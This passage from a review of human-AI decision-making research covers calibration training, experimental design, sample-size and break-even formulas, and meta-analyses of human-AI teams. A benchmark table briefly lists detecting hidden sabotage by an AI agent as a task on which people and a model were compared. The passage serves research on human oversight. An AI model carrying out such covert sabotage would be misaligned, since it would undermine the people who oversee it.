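Telling people whether they were right gives them something other than the AI's confidence to go by. In the study by Li and colleagues, half of the participants learned after every prediction whether it was correct. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's than that of the other participants. Once they were working alone again, the gap between their confidence and the AI's was no longer significantly different from what it had been at the start.

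Ma and colleagues compared three ways to help people match their confidence to their accuracy. Their 241 participants also predicted incomes, but without an AI. One group had to say what might make each answer wrong before giving their confidence. Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third practised on 20 extra cases. After each case, they saw the right answer and whether their confidence had been appropriate. They then saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence.

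| Method | More accurate than no training? | Better calibrated? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering why the answer may be wrong | Yes | Yes | More mental effort |
| Betting on the answer | Yes | No clear difference | Hard to use in serious decisions |
| Practice with feedback | Yes | Yes | Takes time and needs known answers |

People who used none of these methods were the worst calibrated, yet they considered their confidence more appropriate than did people who had thought about being wrong or practised with feedback. Self-reports are therefore a poor way to detect overconfidence.

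The researchers then gave 117 people an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. Those who had practised with feedback were better calibrated and made more accurate final decisions than those who had not. They also rejected less of the AI's correct advice, but followed its wrong advice about as often as the others.

The people who practiced on 20 cases with answers were already right 78% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. The comparison group saw only a few demonstration cases, so much of the benefit may have come from learning to predict incomes. A fairer test would give both groups the same practice and answers, and show only one group how its confidence compared with its accuracy.

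When people who had practised disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence reflected how likely it was to be right, but increased them when the AI was confidently wrong, or right but unsure. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking the AI's calibration before training people to compare their confidence with the AI's.

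In a clinic, a doctor gets a biopsy result only for the marks she decides to biopsy, so she soon learns about her false alarms but may not hear about a missed melanoma for months, if ever. To learn about both kinds of error quickly, she could practice on past images with confirmed diagnoses. She could classify some with the tool and some without it, then see her confidence beside her accuracy, the AI's accuracy on the same images, and how many more she got right with its help. A doctor who edits the model's rules needs this practice too, because a preview of an edit shows only how the model would perform.

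## Testing whether the interaction improved decisions

If doctors decide better after a clinic installs an interactive tool, the improvement could come from the AI's answers, the extra information on the screen or the interaction. To tell these apart, a study has to compare the tool with four alternatives. The sparrow experiment by Bogani and colleagues, in which some people could switch the model's six concepts on and off, included them all:

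| Who decides | Accuracy | What a comparison with the interactive tool isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 73% | The effect of the whole tool |
| AI alone | 80% | What the person adds to the AI |
| Person with a recommendation only | 79% | The effect of everything beyond the recommendation |
| Person with the same information but no way to change it | 82% | The effect of the interaction |
| Person with the interactive tool | 83% | |

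Compared with people working alone, accuracy was six points higher when people saw the recommendation, three points higher again when they also saw the concepts, and one point higher still when they could change them. If the study had compared only people working alone with people who could change the concepts, all ten points would have looked like an effect of the interaction. The last two gains are uncertain, because neither group that saw the concepts was significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the recommendation.

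Many studies lack some of these groups. Bogani and colleagues point out that when Furby and colleagues tested concept sliders with dermatology clinicians, every clinician had the AI's help and could change the concepts. That study therefore cannot show which part of the tool made a difference.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a benchmark, which is the best result anyone could get by combining the person's own first answer with the AI's. If a team does worse than the AI alone, comparing its result with this benchmark shows whether the person had little to add or the two answers were combined badly.

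### Random assignment and counting everyone

A study has to assign people to these groups at random, since doctors who choose to use a new tool may be keener or more skilled than those who don't. It also has to include everyone it assigned in the analysis. About a third of the people with the interactive tool never changed a concept. Leaving them out raises that group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, but this may be because the people who remain were more motivated.

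Excluding participants who fail an attention check can also unbalance the groups. In the sparrow experiment, 196 of 551 recruits failed the check, including 130 who worked without AI and only nine who had the interactive tool. Bogani and colleagues suspect that people who had no AI text to read overlooked the instructions hidden on the screen. To refill the groups, they assigned the last 151 recruits non-randomly. The results were the same when they analysed only the first 400, but the exclusions still probably left an unusually attentive group working without AI. If so, the experiment understated how much the AI helped.

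### Choosing cases and counting time

An experiment should use errors the AI really makes, at about the rate it makes them. Researchers often add errors to have enough to study, as in the house-price experiment where the AI was wrong half the time. Participants who notice the high error rate may become more suspicious of the AI than they would be in real use.

The cases should also include some unlike the AI's training data. Liu and colleagues argue that the usual method, randomly splitting one dataset into training and test cases, tests the AI where it performs best and leaves people little to contribute. In their tasks about defendants, people were less likely to agree with the AI's wrong predictions when the cases differed from the training data.

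A large number of participants cannot make up for a small number of cases. The sparrow experiment used 20 photographs, and the model misclassified only four of them, so all its evidence on how people handle the model's errors comes from those four. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which human-AI teams had beaten both the person and the AI working alone on three tasks. It found that this result should hold for new questions of the same kind in the two tasks that involved classifying reviews, but not in the task that used questions from the law school admission test.

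Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as success. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Experts working with the AI typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual awakenings. But when they used a transparent AI as a quality check, their total counts were often more accurate than the AI's, and the total matters more to a clinician.

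Studies should also report how long decisions take. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking court cases that the defendant has not contested. Reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24–34% faster with the tool, so the benefit is clear. Interactive designs are often slower, which makes a gain in accuracy harder to judge. Suppose doctors take 60 seconds per image with an interactive tool and are right 83% of the time, compared with 40 seconds and 79% with a recommendation. In ten hours, they would get 498 of 600 images right with the interactive tool and 711 of 900 with the recommendation. If the clinic has only 500 images to assess, the interactive tool is better, because doctors would get 20 more of them right.

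### How many people a study needs

Small differences in accuracy require large studies. If r₁ and r₂ are the accuracies of two groups, then:

decisions per group = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

Each group needs about 1,500 independent decisions for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 79% with the recommendation and 83% with the interactive tool, at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.166 + 0.141) / 0.0016, where 7.85 comes from the 80% chance and the 5% level.

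Ten decisions by one person are not independent, because someone who is good at the task tends to get most of them right. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many decisions as it would if they were independent. Each group then needs about 2,860 decisions, or 290 people making ten each. Giving everyone 40 cases would cut this to about 185 people per group, but no number of cases would bring it below about 150.

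Bogani and colleagues had about 85 people per group. By the same rough arithmetic, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so finding no significant difference between 79% and 83% is not good evidence that the two designs work equally well. The comparison that isolates the interaction, 82% against 83%, would need the largest sample, about 4,300 people per group.

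### When a team beats its AI

Let p be the AI's accuracy. Let a be the person's accuracy on cases the AI gets right, and b the person's accuracy on cases it gets wrong. Then:

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Among the people in the sparrow experiment who changed at least one concept, a was 0.91 and b was 0.65. Their model was 80% accurate, so the formula gives them an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 86%, which is higher than the model's alone. If a and b stayed the same with a 95% accurate model, these people would reach 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 90%, about five points lower than the model alone.

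The team and the AI are level when the errors a person corrects equal the right answers she spoils:

(1 − p) × b = p × (1 − a)

Solving for p gives the break-even accuracy:

p = b / (1 − a + b)

The break-even AI accuracy here is 0.65 / 0.74, or about 88%. The team beats any AI less accurate than that.

The same calculation works for other designs, such as the suggested laws and the arguments for and against them in the study of illegal posts by Sekwenz and colleagues:

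| Design | a | b | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal posts, one suggested law | 0.867 | 0.460 | 78% |
| Illegal posts, arguments for and against | 0.820 | 0.740 | 80% |
| Sparrows, everyone with the interactive tool | 0.89 | 0.60 | 85% |
| Sparrows, only those who changed a concept | 0.91 | 0.65 | 88% |

The break-even is only slightly higher for arguments than for a suggestion, because the lower a with arguments offsets much of the gain in b. When the AI is very accurate, a matters much more than b. If the AI is 95% accurate, even a doctor who corrects all its errors will be less accurate than the AI alone if she changes more than 5.3% of its right answers to wrong ones.

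We need a and b separately because how often people follow the AI is a poor measure of accuracy. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which answers the person rejects.

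A hospital might still reasonably keep a doctor who lowers overall accuracy slightly if she prevents a few disastrous mistakes.

### Why a and b may change with a better model

Applying the formula to a stronger model assumes that a and b stay the same. One reason to doubt this is that people may check a more accurate AI less. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that users of such a system may merely comply with it. Less checking would lower b but raise a, and the net effect can be good. If a rose to 0.99 and b fell to 0.30, a team with a 95% accurate AI would be right slightly more often than the AI alone, even though it caught less than a third of the AI's errors.

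A stronger model's remaining errors may also be harder for people to catch. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make a team less accurate. Suppose a doctor suspects melanoma because a mark is black, and the AI classifies it as malignant for the same reason. If she treats the AI's answer as independent support, she counts the colour twice. If a better AI relies on much the same evidence as she does, she double-counts more of it.

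The effect of a design can also depend on the AI's accuracy. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommends an answer with one that only analyses the case (the analyst) and one that argues against the person's view (the devil's advocate). The analyst reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance when the AI was inaccurate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance whether or not the AI was accurate, but it made people reject more correct answers.

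Practice may change a and b too. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly someone could learn when to follow an AI if she saw the right answer after every decision. If she has five levels of confidence and the AI has 20, there are 100 combinations, and she may have to learn the best choice for each. If higher confidence on either side never means a lower chance of the outcome, she needs to learn only one cutoff in the AI's confidence for each of her own five levels. In either case, a study in which each participant makes ten decisions measures beginners.

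Finally, b may be higher when people can talk to the AI. In the experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, people received advice but could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. The same problem may occur even with an interactive tool. In the sparrow experiment, people working alone were right on roughly 70% of the birds the model misclassified, while people who could change the model's concepts were right on 60%, though this difference was not significant.

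Riedl and Weidmann found a different result in a second dataset, in which 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. Chatting with GPT-4o, which was right 71% of the time by itself, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B was right only 39% of the time by itself but still added 16 points, and people improved even on questions the AI could not answer alone. This may be because a model's partial reasoning can help someone reach an answer that the model misses. But the two datasets differed in their tasks, people and AI systems, so the comparison does not prove that conversation caused the different result.

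### Where stronger models still err

If the experiments with 60–80% accurate models are a guide, a 2026 system will usually make people more accurate than they are alone. They are much less likely to be more accurate than the system itself, unless they can find its remaining errors without overriding its correct answers.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for such errors in GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025. They compared it with the majority answer of people recruited online:

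| Task | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Factual questions that need a search | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Questions about long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Very hard expert questions | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Spotting hidden sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Spotting a player with a hidden agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% |

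The model still made many errors, but these people could correct few of them. They did better than the model only at spotting hidden agendas, by one case out of 60. When the short factual questions are excluded, people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of items, less than a third of the model's errors. Experts would presumably catch more. Newer models are stronger than GPT-5-mini, so members of the public would probably find even fewer errors to correct.

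Finding those errors was also difficult. The researchers tried handing questions to people when the AI was unsure, but this raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3% because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

They then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points when the AI was right and 5.3 points, which was not a significant gain, when it was wrong. So the options mainly helped people adopt right answers.

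Splitting questions into parts and asking people about the parts the AI was unsure of added 25 points on long texts and 10 on factual searches, but nothing on deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether anyone in it was being deceptive.

### What the averages across studies show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in units of standard deviation so that results from different tasks could be compared. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of ten points, a difference of 0.23 is 2.3 points.

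On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 0.23 gap disappeared among studies from 2022–23.

The result depended on the task. Teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of answers, but better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, since it was based on only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can take over, while in most decision tasks the person and the AI each make the whole decision.

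Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In two experiments, one on fake hotel reviews and one on bird photographs, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

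Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. The update covers generative AI, and almost all of its studies are different from those in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by 0.35. The second gap shrank to 0.20 when they left out unusual experiments. The AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two performed more alike on creation tasks. This may help explain why the earlier results differed between the two kinds of task.

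Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person improved on the AI alone. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

Both averages may also understate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people found out whether their answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31. When people had both explanations and feedback, teams did better by 0.30, although the margin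 of error included zero. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could account for the gap.
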